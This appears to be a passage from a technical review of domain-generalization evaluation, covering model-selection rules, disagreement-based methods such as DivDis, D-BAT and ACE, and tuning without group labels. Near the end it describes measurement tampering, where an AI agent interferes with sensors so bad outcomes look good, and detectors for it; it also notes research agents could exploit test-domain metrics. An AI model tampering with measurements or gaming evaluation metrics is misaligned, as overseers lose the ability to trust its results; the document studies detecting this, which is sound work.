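The study separately claims that ERM outperformed previously published results, but the evidence for this is less clear than for its findings about selection rules. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspected the gains came from a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. They also said the result doesn't refute earlier work,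 because the competing methods might improve by as much with the same advantages.

The 2021 version supports this caution. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on five datasets by nearly 4 points, while augmentation added about half a point. The larger network alone could therefore explain ERM's lead over published results from smaller networks. By then that lead had also shrunk to 0.3 points on average, and on PACS a newer method, RSC, had a published score 2.3 points above ERM's. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2% on PACS and ERM scored 85.5%. The disappearance of RSC's lead could be due to the tuning, the implementation or both.

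The comparison between selection rules avoids this problem, because the networks, data and augmentation are the same under every rule. But the comparison depends on how many settings are searched. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched 100 settings for ERM on PACS instead of 20, accuracy under training-domain validation barely changed, from 85.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.4% under leave-one-domain-out validation and from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection. A larger search may therefore help more under some rules than others, although a single sweep on one dataset is weak evidence.

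The 2021 paper acknowledges that a broad claim such as "no algorithm beats ERM" is impossible to prove. Its result applies to the fourteen algorithms it tested, with the networks, search ranges and datasets it used, and readers have to judge how relevant that is.

### Two recommendations and a restriction

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that every domain-generalization algorithm specify its own method of model selection, and they regarded an algorithm without one as incomplete. They reasoned that choosing a setting, like fitting the model, requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRM assumes that the link between shape and label is stable while the link between colour and label is not. Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, which rewards the use of colour. Using it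 to select an IRM model therefore contradicts the assumption under which the model was trained.

They also recommended that researchers label any result based on oracle selection and state how they limited access to the test domain. This lets researchers study unfinished methods without misleading readers. In particular, they should not compare an oracle result with a baseline tuned without the oracle.

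The 2020 version adds a restriction for synthetic datasets. The designers of Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST know in advance which features will generalize, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered it "off-limits" to use too much prior knowledge, for example by training on randomly rotated digits for Rotated MNIST. They thought it sensible to use such knowledge with natural domains.

As augmentation for its natural datasets, DomainBed randomly changes the colours of training images and turns 10% of them grey. These steps are ordinary for photographs, but on Colored MNIST they would weaken the planted feature, colour, and turning every image grey would remove it. DomainBed therefore uses no augmentation on either MNIST dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which works when a practitioner happens to remove the spurious ones. Someone who planted the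 feature already knows which one to remove.

### Can a better validation set replace the oracle?

If training-domain validation fails because its images contain the spurious correlation, removing the correlation from those images should help. Li and colleagues tested this. They first trained a network to predict an image's domain from its class label and a representation of the image. On Colored MNIST, the representation has to capture colour, because the link between colour and label distinguishes the domains. They then paired each validation image with one that had a similar representation but the opposite label. For example, a red digit labelled 1 is paired with a red digit labelled 0, so colour no longer predicts the label.

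Selecting models with the balanced validation set, without changing training, raised IRM's accuracy on the −90% test domain from 10.2% to 40.1%, ERM's from 10.0% to 30.7%, and VREx's from 10.2% to 49.9%. This selection used no images from the test domain. ERM did about as well as with oracle selection, but IRM still fell well short of its oracle results. The IRM and VREx figures also have standard errors of about 5 points. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the validation data were a large part of the problem.

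When Li and colleagues balanced the training data as well, ERM reached 69.7% on the −90% domain and IRM reached 67.6%, so IRM's advantage disappeared once colour stopped being useful. The approach requires domain labels and assumes that whatever distinguishes the domains within a class is spurious. That assumption holds for Colored MNIST because its designers made only colour differ between domains within a class. If the drawing style of the digits had also differed, the method could have treated useful information as spurious.

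Another option is to reserve an extra domain for validation. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared this with training-domain validation for eight algorithms, using intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. None of the algorithms consistently did significantly better than ERM on the real X-ray data. Some did slightly better on intensive-care records to which Zhang and colleagues had added an artificial shift, but only when the spurious correlation was strong.

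In one of these shifts, Zhang and colleagues planted a copy of the correct label in the records and flipped it with a different probability in each domain. In the strongest case, the probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the training domains, 0.5 in the validation domain and 0.9 in the test domain. At 0.5, the copy carries no information, so a model that relies on it does no better than chance on the validation domain, and researchers would probably reject that model. Zhang and colleagues say openly that they intended the validation domain to represent limited information from a site closer to the one where a hospital would use the model, which is a reasonable scenario. But they could place the validation domain between the training and test domains only because they knew which feature they had planted.

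### What fixed rules leave open

DomainBed fixes the rule for choosing between settings, but researchers still decide which settings to search and which pretrained network to start from. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a researcher could use test results to narrow the search range and then follow DomainBed's procedure. The researcher would correctly report using training-domain validation, and readers could not tell from the results that test data had shaped the search.

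Oracle selection added between 0.07 and 1.26 points on two large natural datasets, DomainNet and NICO++ (photographs with different backgrounds and conditions). Requiring one setting to work for three test domains reduced that gain by 35% to 79%. These gains are small compared with the effect of oracle selection on Colored MNIST, but it can add more on other natural datasets, as ERM's 5.5-point gain on Terra Incognita shows.

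Yu and colleagues are more concerned about pretraining. DomainBed starts from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, many of which resemble images in the test domains. On Office-Home, training only the last layer of this network gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Learning more from the training domains made the result worse, so the knowledge that mattered for the test domain apparently came from ImageNet. With a network pretrained without labels, training the whole network did better, at 57.3% compared with 43.4% for the last layer alone.

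Changing the pretraining and using several test domains where possible also changed the ranking of algorithms. RSC went from seventh of ten to second, and Fishr from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of training, came first on every leaderboard. It beat ERM by 3.3 points on both the old leaderboard and one new one, and by 2.0 on another. This is the best evidence that a method can beat ERM under fixed rules, and it limits how far the original one-point finding extends. None of these leaderboards includes a planted feature, though.

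Better pretraining doesn't seem to solve the planted-feature problem either. Li and colleagues trained a final layer on top of CLIP and EVA, networks pretrained on very large image collections. The largest versions reached over 98% on PACS but averaged 52.5% and 51.3% on Colored MNIST, about the same as ordinary ERM.

### Recent practice

Training-domain validation is still a standard choice. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it throughout. *DGSAM* (2025) also describes choosing models on validation data from the source domains, but it refers to "leave-one-out cross-validation", in which each domain is left out in turn as the test domain. A reader could easily mistake this for DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out selection rule, which in 2020 gave ERM a score on Colored MNIST 18 points lower than training-domain validation did.

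*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues for oracle selection because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new domain. It reports oracle results in the main text and training-domain results in an appendix, and says it searched 5 settings rather than 20. This follows the recommendation to label oracle results. The argument for oracle selection is sensible for many applications, but it doesn't support the claim that an algorithm can find the intended feature without target labels.

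Gains over ERM still depend heavily on the set-up. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when only the layers above a frozen pretrained network were trained. When the whole network was trained, its method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, which left little room for a difference, but the result doesn't suggest that the gain would carry over to ordinary training.

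Baseline scores can vary as much as the improvements do. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for a newer method, SAGM. SAGM leads ERM by 2.6 points in that comparison, but would lead by only 0.7 points against the 85.7% that ERM reached in DomainBed in 2020. The two studies may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the lead is false, but it shows why each paper's baseline needs careful tuning.

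*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), a good example of disclosure, compares ways of choosing among 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs. Its authors developed their rule and its threshold on PACS, then fixed both before applying them to 360 runs on two other datasets. They disclose that they had not fixed in advance how to aggregate results, and they call the comparisons that depend on that choice exploratory.

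AI research agents raise the same issue. *FML-bench* (2026) asks them to improve on ERM on Colored MNIST, with average accuracy on unseen test domains as the main goal, and shows them a metric and the history of earlier steps. If that metric includes test-domain accuracy, every step is an oracle query. The prompt also names the dataset, so an agent that knows Colored MNIST, or guesses from the name that colour matters, could remove the colour without detecting any ambiguity.

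### What carries over to ambiguity detection

A method for detecting ambiguity also has settings, such as how strongly it pushes its heads to disagree, and these can play the same role as λ in IRM. If researchers choose them by accuracy on labelled target data, they have an oracle result and should tune the baselines in the same way. The most useful report would score the same runs under at least two selection rules, since that comparison revealed the source of IRM's advantage.

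The size of the effect doesn't carry over to strictly ambiguous datasets, because Colored MNIST isn't one. When its hard domain is held out for testing, label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in the pooled training data, so validation on the training domains favours the wrong rule. In the cow-and-camel example, animal and background are completely correlated, so both rules score 100% on source data. Source validation then favours neither rule, and the choice between runs depends on chance or on small differences unrelated to the intended feature. Oracle selection could add more or less than the 11.7 points seen with IRM, depending on how often training finds the animal rule by itself.

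Some of the remedies also stop working under complete correlation. IRM needs the strength of the spurious correlation to differ between domains, as it does between 90% and 80%, so it would not penalize a background that matched the animal in every domain. The balanced validation set needs exceptions to the correlation, such as red digits with each label, and there would be none if no cows appeared on sand and no camels on grass.

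The finding that few algorithms beat ERM is weak evidence about ambiguity detection. It comes mostly from datasets with natural shifts in style or location, where no single planted feature competes with the intended one. DomainBed also scores only the accuracy of one final model, so a method that found both the intended rule and the spurious one but couldn't choose between them would score no higher for it.

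Methods such as DivDis also use unlabelled target data, which DomainBed's algorithms do not have access to. A gain over ERM is therefore more plausible for these methods, but it may depend on how many photographs of cows on sand the researchers chose to include in that data.

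## What do disagreement-based methods assume about the unlabelled data?

Disagreement-based methods such as DivDis use unlabelled target photographs to make their heads disagree. Even without labels, these photographs carry information because somebody chose them. The heads have many chances to split into an animal rule and a background rule if half of the photographs show an animal on the wrong background, but very few if only one in a hundred does.

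*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a second method of this kind, D-BAT, at about the same time as DivDis. Daniels and colleagues later proposed ACE. The three methods use different losses to reward disagreement, and each loss amounts to a guess about the mix rate, which is how often the features conflict in the target data. In a planted test, the experimenters set that rate themselves.

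### Three ways to reward disagreement

On source data, all three methods use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is low when a head gives a high probability to the correct label. They differ in what they add for the target data.

DivDis penalizes the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads:

MI(i, j) = Σa,b P(a, b) · ln[ P(a, b) / (Pi(a) · Pj(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the share of target photographs for which head i predicts class a and head j predicts class b. Pi(a) and Pj(b) are the shares for each head alone. In training, DivDis calculates these shares from the heads' predicted probabilities. Mutual information is zero when the predictions are statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to guess the other's. The full loss is

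Σi CE(i) + λ1 · Σi≠j MI(i, j) + λ2 · Σi KL(Pi ‖ P0)

where CE(i) is head i's cross-entropy on source data and λ1 and λ2 are weights. The last term is optional. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to measure how far a head's overall mix of predicted labels is from a reference mix P0, which can simply be the mix of source labels. Without this term, a head could become independent of the other by giving every target photograph the same label.

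Lee and colleagues chose independence rather than disagreement alone because two heads can disagree while using the same feature. For example, a head and its exact opposite disagree on every target photograph, but both use the same feature.

D-BAT rewards disagreement directly. It trains a first model in the ordinary way and then trains a second model to minimize

CE(2) + α · mean of −ln[ p1(0) · p2(1) + p1(1) · p2(0) ]

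The mean is over target photographs, p1(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0, and α is a weight. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its label at random from its predicted probabilities. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other because they found joint training unstable.

The justification for the loss is a worst-case argument. If the true rule is one of those that fit the source data, the first model's error on target data can't exceed its disagreement there with whichever of those rules differs from it most. Searching for that rule is therefore a sensible way to find out how wrong the first model could be. It is less clearly a way to find the second feature, because the most different rule may not match anything a person would recognize.

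ACE asks for disagreement on only some of the target photographs. At each training step, it does the following:

1. For each pattern of disagreement g, such as "head 1 predicts cow and head 2 predicts camel", it calculates how probable that pattern is for every target photograph, by multiplying the heads' probabilities.
2. It selects the kg photographs with the highest probability. Here kg is N · r̄g rounded down, N is the number of target photographs, and r̄g is an assumed lower bound on the share of photographs that really belong to pattern g.
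3. It trains the heads to produce the pattern more confidently on the selected photographs and asks for no disagreement on the rest.

The target loss is

Σg (λg / kg) · Σx Σj −ln pj(cgj | x)

where x runs over the selected photographs, j runs over the heads, cgj is the label that pattern g assigns to head j, and λg is a weight. Small initial differences between the heads therefore grow. Daniels and colleagues also expect confident predictions to push each head's decision boundary into the gaps between clusters of similar inputs. This helps only if human concepts are separated by such gaps, which they assume.

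### The guess inside each loss

Call the animal rule and the background rule the true pair. Daniels and colleagues describe a loss as proper if no other pair of heads can achieve a lower value than the true pair. For two features with two values each, they prove the following conditions:

- The DivDis loss is proper only if the features are independent on target data. This happens when the mix rate equals P1(0) · P2(1) + P1(1) · P2(0), where P1 and P2 are now the shares of each feature's values. If both features are balanced, the required rate is 0.5.
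- The D-BAT loss is proper only if the features disagree on every target input, which is a mix rate of 1.
- The ACE loss is proper only if the assumed lower bound for each pattern of disagreement is no higher than the pattern's true share.

An example shows what happens when a condition fails. Suppose there are 1,000 target photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and half with grass and half with sand. The features disagree on 100 of them, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, so the mix rate is 0.1. The remaining 900 are 450 cows on grass and 450 camels on sand. The mutual information of the true pair is

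0.9 · ln(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and two balanced features can share at most 0.69 nats.

If the animal head stays the same but the background head's answer changes on 200 of the cows on grass and 200 of the camels on sand, the heads disagree on 500 photographs, 250 in each direction, and their mutual information is zero. DivDis gives this artificial pair a lower target loss than the true pair, even though the background head now classifies the background correctly on only 600 of the 1,000 photographs.

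The source labels should discourage this, because a head that mislabels cows on grass in the target data will probably do so in the source data too, but the source loss may be too weak to prevent it. Suppose the second head can't distinguish source photographs from similar target photographs, and gives the correct source label a probability of only 5/9 on all of them. This reduces the mutual information to zero, with a source loss of −ln(5/9) = 0.59. Lee and colleagues used λ1 = 10 for Waterbirds-CC. At that weight, removing 0.37 nats reduces the mutual information term by at least 3.7 under the formula above, so the artificial pair has the lower total loss.

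If the head can tell source data from target data, it can disagree on target photographs without increasing its source loss. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to find diverse features when it is easier to distinguish source data from target data than to find such features.

D-BAT's target loss is even further from its minimum in this example. If both heads in the true pair assign 99% probability to their answers, each of the 900 photographs on which they agree adds 3.9 to the sum and each of the other 100 adds 0.02, for an average of 3.5. Two heads that disagreed on every photograph would average 0.02. Only the source loss and a small α limit how much the second model disagrees with the first.

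With an overall lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects 50 photographs for each pattern. A confident true pair produces the right pattern on all 100 selected photographs, so its loss is close to zero. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 250 for each pattern, and 400 of the 500 are ordinary cows on grass or camels on sand. The loss then pushes the heads to disagree about those 400.

A proper loss doesn't guarantee success, because other pairs of heads may achieve an equally low loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that even ERM is proper in this sense, since the true pair fits the source labels perfectly. At a mix rate of 0.5, many pairs have zero mutual information, and DivDis relies on the network's biases to find the true pair among them. ACE with a very low bound has a similar problem, since it requires only a few confident disagreements.

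The proof for ACE also treats the target data as one fixed set, whereas training uses small batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target images. If the true mix rate and the lower bound are both 0.1, split evenly between two patterns, ACE selects three images per pattern from each batch. But each pattern then makes up only 5% of the data, and a random batch contains fewer than three examples of a given pattern about 37% of the time. The dataset can therefore meet the condition even when many batches don't, which is a reason to set the bound below the true rate.

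### How experimenters build the target data

Lee and colleagues also made the features completely correlated in two other benchmarks, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences), as in Waterbirds-CC. For all three, their unlabelled target data came from the original validation sets, which contain all combinations of the features. Daniels and colleagues used variants of the same three benchmarks. The table describes these variants and gives the shares of target inputs in the two groups where the features conflict.

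| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Source data | Conflicting groups in target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background | Land birds on land, waterbirds on water | 40% and 10% |
| CelebA-CC | Hair colour | Gender | Blond women, dark-haired men | 49% and 1% |
| MultiNLI-CC-Binary | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" | Contradictions with negation words, other pairs without them | 3% and 47% |

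The benchmark names don't always refer to the same task. In the Lee version, CelebA-CC is a set of four tasks with different pairs of attributes, such as wavy hair and high cheekbones, and MultiNLI-CC keeps three classes instead of two. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

DivDis did much better than ERM on most of these tasks. On MultiNLI-CC, its worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 22.8% for ERM. But it did worse than ERM on the CelebA task with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious feature (67.1% vs. 71.9%). This may be because the two attributes weren't independent in the target data, but ERM's score also suggests that ERM wasn't relying entirely on cheekbones, so DivDis had less to correct.

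All three datasets in the table have a default mix rate of about 0.5, which suits DivDis when at least one feature is balanced. In Waterbirds-CC, the match is almost exact. One type of bird makes up 79% of the target images and each background makes up half, so if bird type and background were independent, the mix rate would be 0.79 · 0.5 + 0.21 · 0.5 = 0.5. Lee and colleagues inherited this balance from the original benchmark, so there is no reason to think they adjusted it to favour their method, but it still comes from people who knew which two features mattered.

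Lee and colleagues also built target data themselves. For MNIST-CIFAR, they paired digits and vehicles without any correlation, which again gives a rate of about 0.5. For the chest X-rays, they balanced images with and without a drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis reached an AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ERM. A standard method that used the same unlabelled images reached 0.721, so access to the images doesn't explain most of the gain. A hospital that hadn't noticed the drains would have X-rays in their natural proportions, and the experiment doesn't show whether DivDis would have done as well on those.

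Experimenters choose the mix rate and also which features stop being correlated in the target data. In Waterbirds-CC, the target images come from the same process as the source images, and the pairing of bird and background is the main thing that changes, so the heads have little else to disagree about. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the target set can specify "the directions of functional variation that are most important to us". In photographs from a new farm, the camera, the season and the breed of cow might all change together, and the heads could disagree based on any of these. Daniels and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of ACE, because heads that fit the source data can still disagree based on unrelated features.

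Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data that didn't match the test data. On their version of MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy when its unlabelled images combined digits with cars and trucks, as the test images did. When they replaced the vehicles in the unlabelled images with other CIFAR categories, such as frogs and cats, accuracy fell to 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ERM. On a similar dataset with clothing instead of vehicles, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.0%. D-BAT can therefore use less closely matched data, though it may lose much of its advantage over ERM.

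The same results show that a loss can be useful even when it isn't proper. In the matched clothing data, the digit was random, so the features disagreed on only about half the images, but D-BAT still reached 94.8%. Pagliardini and colleagues' theorem about diverse features instead assumes that the unlabelled data come from outside the source distribution, which in the cow-and-camel example would mean only cows on sand and camels on grass. In practice, a small α reduces the pressure on the second model to disagree.

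Both methods have also worked on data where nobody set a mix rate. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, has unlabelled images from hospitals absent from the source data. DivDis reached 90.4% there, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different hospital, while ERM reached 80.3%. These are good results for adaptation to a new hospital, but weaker evidence that the heads exposed an ambiguity, because nobody knows which candidate rules they should have found.

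### What happened when the mix rate changed

Daniels and colleagues tested how much the mix rate matters. They used six datasets with complete correlation: the three in the table above, a simple two-dimensional task, and two image sets that pair a digit with a vehicle or an item of clothing. They set the target mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 and ran every configuration with three random seeds. They compared DivDis, D-BAT and two versions of ACE, with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, against ERM, and scored each by its gain in accuracy on both the intended and the spurious feature.

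The next table compares the theory with the result. The middle columns extend the example of 1,000 balanced photographs, and the last column gives the best method in the experiment.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information of the true pair | D-BAT: photographs on which the true pair agrees | ACE 0.1: selected photographs without a conflict | ACE 0.5: selected photographs without a conflict | Best method |
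|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 900 | 0 of 100 | 400 of 500 | ACE 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 nats | 750 | 0 of 100 | 250 of 500 | No winner stated |
| 0.5 | 0 | 500 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 500 | ACE 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 nats | 250 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 500 | ACE 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 500 | ACE 0.5 |

DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both got worse as the rate moved away from these values. ACE 0.5 still beat them at both rates. Benoit and colleagues independently found the same best rate for each method, with losses of up to 30 percentage points at other rates.

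ACE depends on the mix rate too. The version with a bound of 0.5 did poorly at lower rates, as expected. The version with a bound of 0.1 got worse as the rate rose, even though its loss remained proper throughout. At high rates, this loss requires disagreement on only a small share of the conflicting inputs, so it pushes the heads less strongly to separate completely. Neither version did better at every rate, so someone who doesn't know the rate would have to choose between them or estimate the rate from the data.

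Daniels and colleagues also had to choose between two forms of the ACE loss. One sets a separate lower bound for each pattern of disagreement, while the other pools the patterns and selects the most probable disagreements overall. In CelebA-CC, only 1% of the target images show blond men, so splitting an overall bound of 0.1 evenly between the two patterns would require 5% of such images and make the loss improper. Daniels and colleagues used separate bounds for the three balanced datasets and pooled selection for the three imbalanced ones. Performance changed significantly when they swapped the two forms. A practitioner can't see whether conflicts between the features will be balanced, only whether the source labels are.

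Results on the original Waterbirds, where bird type and background are incompletely correlated, suggest that DivDis doesn't always recover both features, even at a favourable mix rate. Its heads reached 91.0% average accuracy on birds but only 72.9% on backgrounds, compared with 92.8% and 90.7% for ACE 0.5. The difference hardly matters to a practitioner who only wants a bird classifier, but it matters more for detecting ambiguity, because a poorly defined second head makes it harder to tell what the heads disagree about.

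### Who did the matching, and who ran the comparison

In this experiment, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match the heads to features. With two heads, there are two possible matchings, so choosing one takes one bit of information. With four heads and four features, there would be 24 matchings, and choosing one would take about 4.6 bits.

That one bit can change the score a lot. Suppose the heads have split perfectly into animal and background, and the two features are independent in the test data. The right matching gives 100% on both features and the wrong one gives 50% on both, so a random matching averages 75%. Two heads that both follow the background would also average 75%, with 100% on the background and 50% on the animal. Without oracle matching, a perfect split and no split would therefore get the same average score.

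ACE's developers ran the comparison. Aligned AI, a company where two of them work, part-funded the research, and a footnote marks the method as patent pending. The choice of settings may also have affected the results. Daniels and colleagues gave D-BAT weights of 0.01 to 0.3, although they report that its developers found 0.0001 to 0.01 effective. A larger weight makes a wrong assumption about the mix rate more harmful. The team's DivDis runs on the original Waterbirds had much lower worst-group accuracy than Lee and colleagues had reported. The finding that each loss has a preferred mix rate is well supported, because it follows from the proofs and Benoit and colleagues confirmed it for DivDis and D-BAT. ACE's lead over the other two methods is less certain until someone else repeats the experiment.

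### When the assumption comes from the problem

Researchers can make assumptions about conflicts between features without having planted those conflicts. Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with sensors so that a bad outcome looks good. A detector trained on trusted data, where the measurements are always accurate, could learn either "the outcome is good" or "the measurements look good". The two rules give different answers only on untrusted data, where the agent may have tampered with the sensors.

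In this benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome really is good, so conflicts occur in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues used this fact to train ACE on a single pattern of disagreement. They also used it to choose which head to keep without target labels, since the intended head must be the one that predicts a bad outcome whenever the two disagree. A reader can judge whether the assumption of one-way conflict would hold for a particular agent.

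They tested ACE on two of the benchmark's datasets with eight random seeds. On one, its AUC was within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for measurements that contradict one another. On the other, it clearly beat the two simpler baselines but not the best method. DivDis scored lower than ACE on both.

The lower bound was again 0.1, and about 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the untrusted data were fake. Someone deploying such a detector could infer the direction of the conflicts from the purpose of tampering, but would usually not know how often the agent tampers. If tampering were rare, a bound of 0.1 would train the heads to disagree about honest measurements.

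## Can these methods be tuned without labels that reveal the spurious feature?

Disagreement-based methods have settings to tune, such as the weight of the disagreement loss, and ACE also needs a lower bound on the mix rate. Researchers often report tuning a method without group labels, the annotations of the spurious feature's value for each example. They can still learn a lot about the intended feature from class labels, because the label of one photograph whose animal and background match different classes is enough to tell the animal rule from the background rule.

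Researchers can tune a method on four kinds of data, listed here from most to least revealing:

- Target data with class labels and group labels, which give worst-group accuracy.
- Target data with class labels only, which give average target accuracy.
- Labelled source data together with unlabelled target data.
- Labelled source data alone.

### The cost of removing group labels

Lee and colleagues used the original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets to compare DivDis with three methods designed for incomplete correlation. None of the three needs group labels for training.

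JTT, short for "Just Train Twice", trains an ordinary model for a few epochs and records the training examples it gets wrong. If the model has learned the background by then, most of these examples will be birds on the wrong background. JTT then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. The length of the first stage matters because a model that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong.

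LfF, short for "Learning from Failure", trains two networks. The first uses a loss that exaggerates whatever is easy to learn:

(1 − s^γ) / γ

Here s is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is s^γ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 0.7, an example with s = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93 and an example with s = 0.1 has a weight of 0.20, so the network learns much less from examples whose correct labels it gives a low probability. LfF then trains the second network with more weight on the examples that the first one gets wrong. The third method, CVaR DRO, concentrates on the fraction of examples with the highest loss.

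The table shows Lee and colleagues' comparison. Both accuracy columns give worst-group accuracy on test data but differ in the measure used to choose the settings. The last column gives the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | −24.2 |
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | −4.6 |
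| Waterbirds | LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | −33.9 |
| Waterbirds | CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | −13.9 |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% | −40.5 |
| CelebA | LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% | −52.8 |
| CelebA | CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | −28.3 |
| CelebA | DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 |

Average accuracy can hide a very poor result on a small group. The smaller of the two conflicting groups makes up about 10% of the Waterbirds validation photographs. If JTT's accuracy on that group alone fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, its average accuracy would fall by only 2.4 points. In CelebA, where fewer than 1% of the photographs show blond men, a drop from 81.1% to 40.6% on that group would lower the average by less than 0.4 points, and a tiny improvement on the other photographs would outweigh it.

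DivDis lost much less than the others, but it also had unlabelled target photographs and 16 target labels for choosing a head, and Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other three methods from the JTT paper. They correctly point out that earlier methods also used labelled target data for tuning. They also say that tuning on average accuracy assumes labelled target data, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform without target labels. On CelebA, DivDis was insensitive to the tuning measure but did much worse than JTT or LfF tuned with group labels.

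Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a more even comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tested seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained each combination five times. Four of the methods only balance the data, by reweighting or subsampling either the classes or the groups.

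The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The last column subtracts the losses that Idrissi and colleagues report for selection by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected with group labels | Selected without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
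| Subsampling classes | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group labels helped more in validation than in training. Reweighting the classes, with group labels used only for selection, reached 76.2%, while the best method that used them only for training reached 68.4%. JTT did slightly better than ERM with group labels in validation, but 3.5 points worse without them.

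When Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to select an ERM model on Waterbirds, it reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group, almost the same as JTT's 85.6%. They selected the training epoch as well as the settings, so with up to 360 epochs and 50 combinations of settings, there were as many as 18,000 candidates. This gave the group labels many opportunities to influence the result for every method, including ERM, which has no mechanism for dealing with spurious features.

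### How the validation data steer the choice

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the validation distribution itself. For each method, they trained nine models with different learning rates and weight decays, and selected among them by a weighted accuracy:

Acc(α) = Σg pg^α · Accg / Σg pg^α

Accg is the accuracy on group g, and pg is the group's share of the training data. At α = 1, the weights match the groups' shares of the training data. At α = 0, all groups count equally, and negative values give the rarest groups the most weight. Shrestha and colleagues used seven values of α from −1 to 2.

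A researcher's choice of α can largely determine which feature the selected model uses. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the data. One model follows the background and scores 100% on matching photographs and 0% on conflicting ones, while another follows the bird and scores 90% on both. The background model scores higher at α = 1, by 95% to 90%, but the bird model scores higher at α = 0, by 90% to 50%. The choice switches at about α = 0.75.

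On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for Group DRO, group reweighting and RUBi, which all use the spurious feature's labels in training. It varied little for two others, IRM and LNL, but neither improved on ordinary training. Shrestha and colleagues ran the CelebA models only once, so some of the variation may come from the random seed.

They also could not reproduce LfF's published result. According to them, the original LfF paper fixed γ at 0.7 and gave no details of model selection. With that value, they obtained 86% accuracy on the rarest CelebA group but low accuracy on the others. They obtained the best balanced test accuracy with γ = 0.1, which makes the loss much closer to ordinary cross-entropy. Even so, LfF averaged 77.8% over the groups, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

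LfF did better on Biased MNIST, a dataset that Shrestha and colleagues built with seven spurious features, including the digit's colour, its position and the background texture. LfF averaged 56.6%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training and 27.2% for Group DRO. Methods given labels for one of the features generally relied less on that feature but still used the others. Group labels therefore help with the feature that someone thought to annotate, and in a planted test that feature determines the score.

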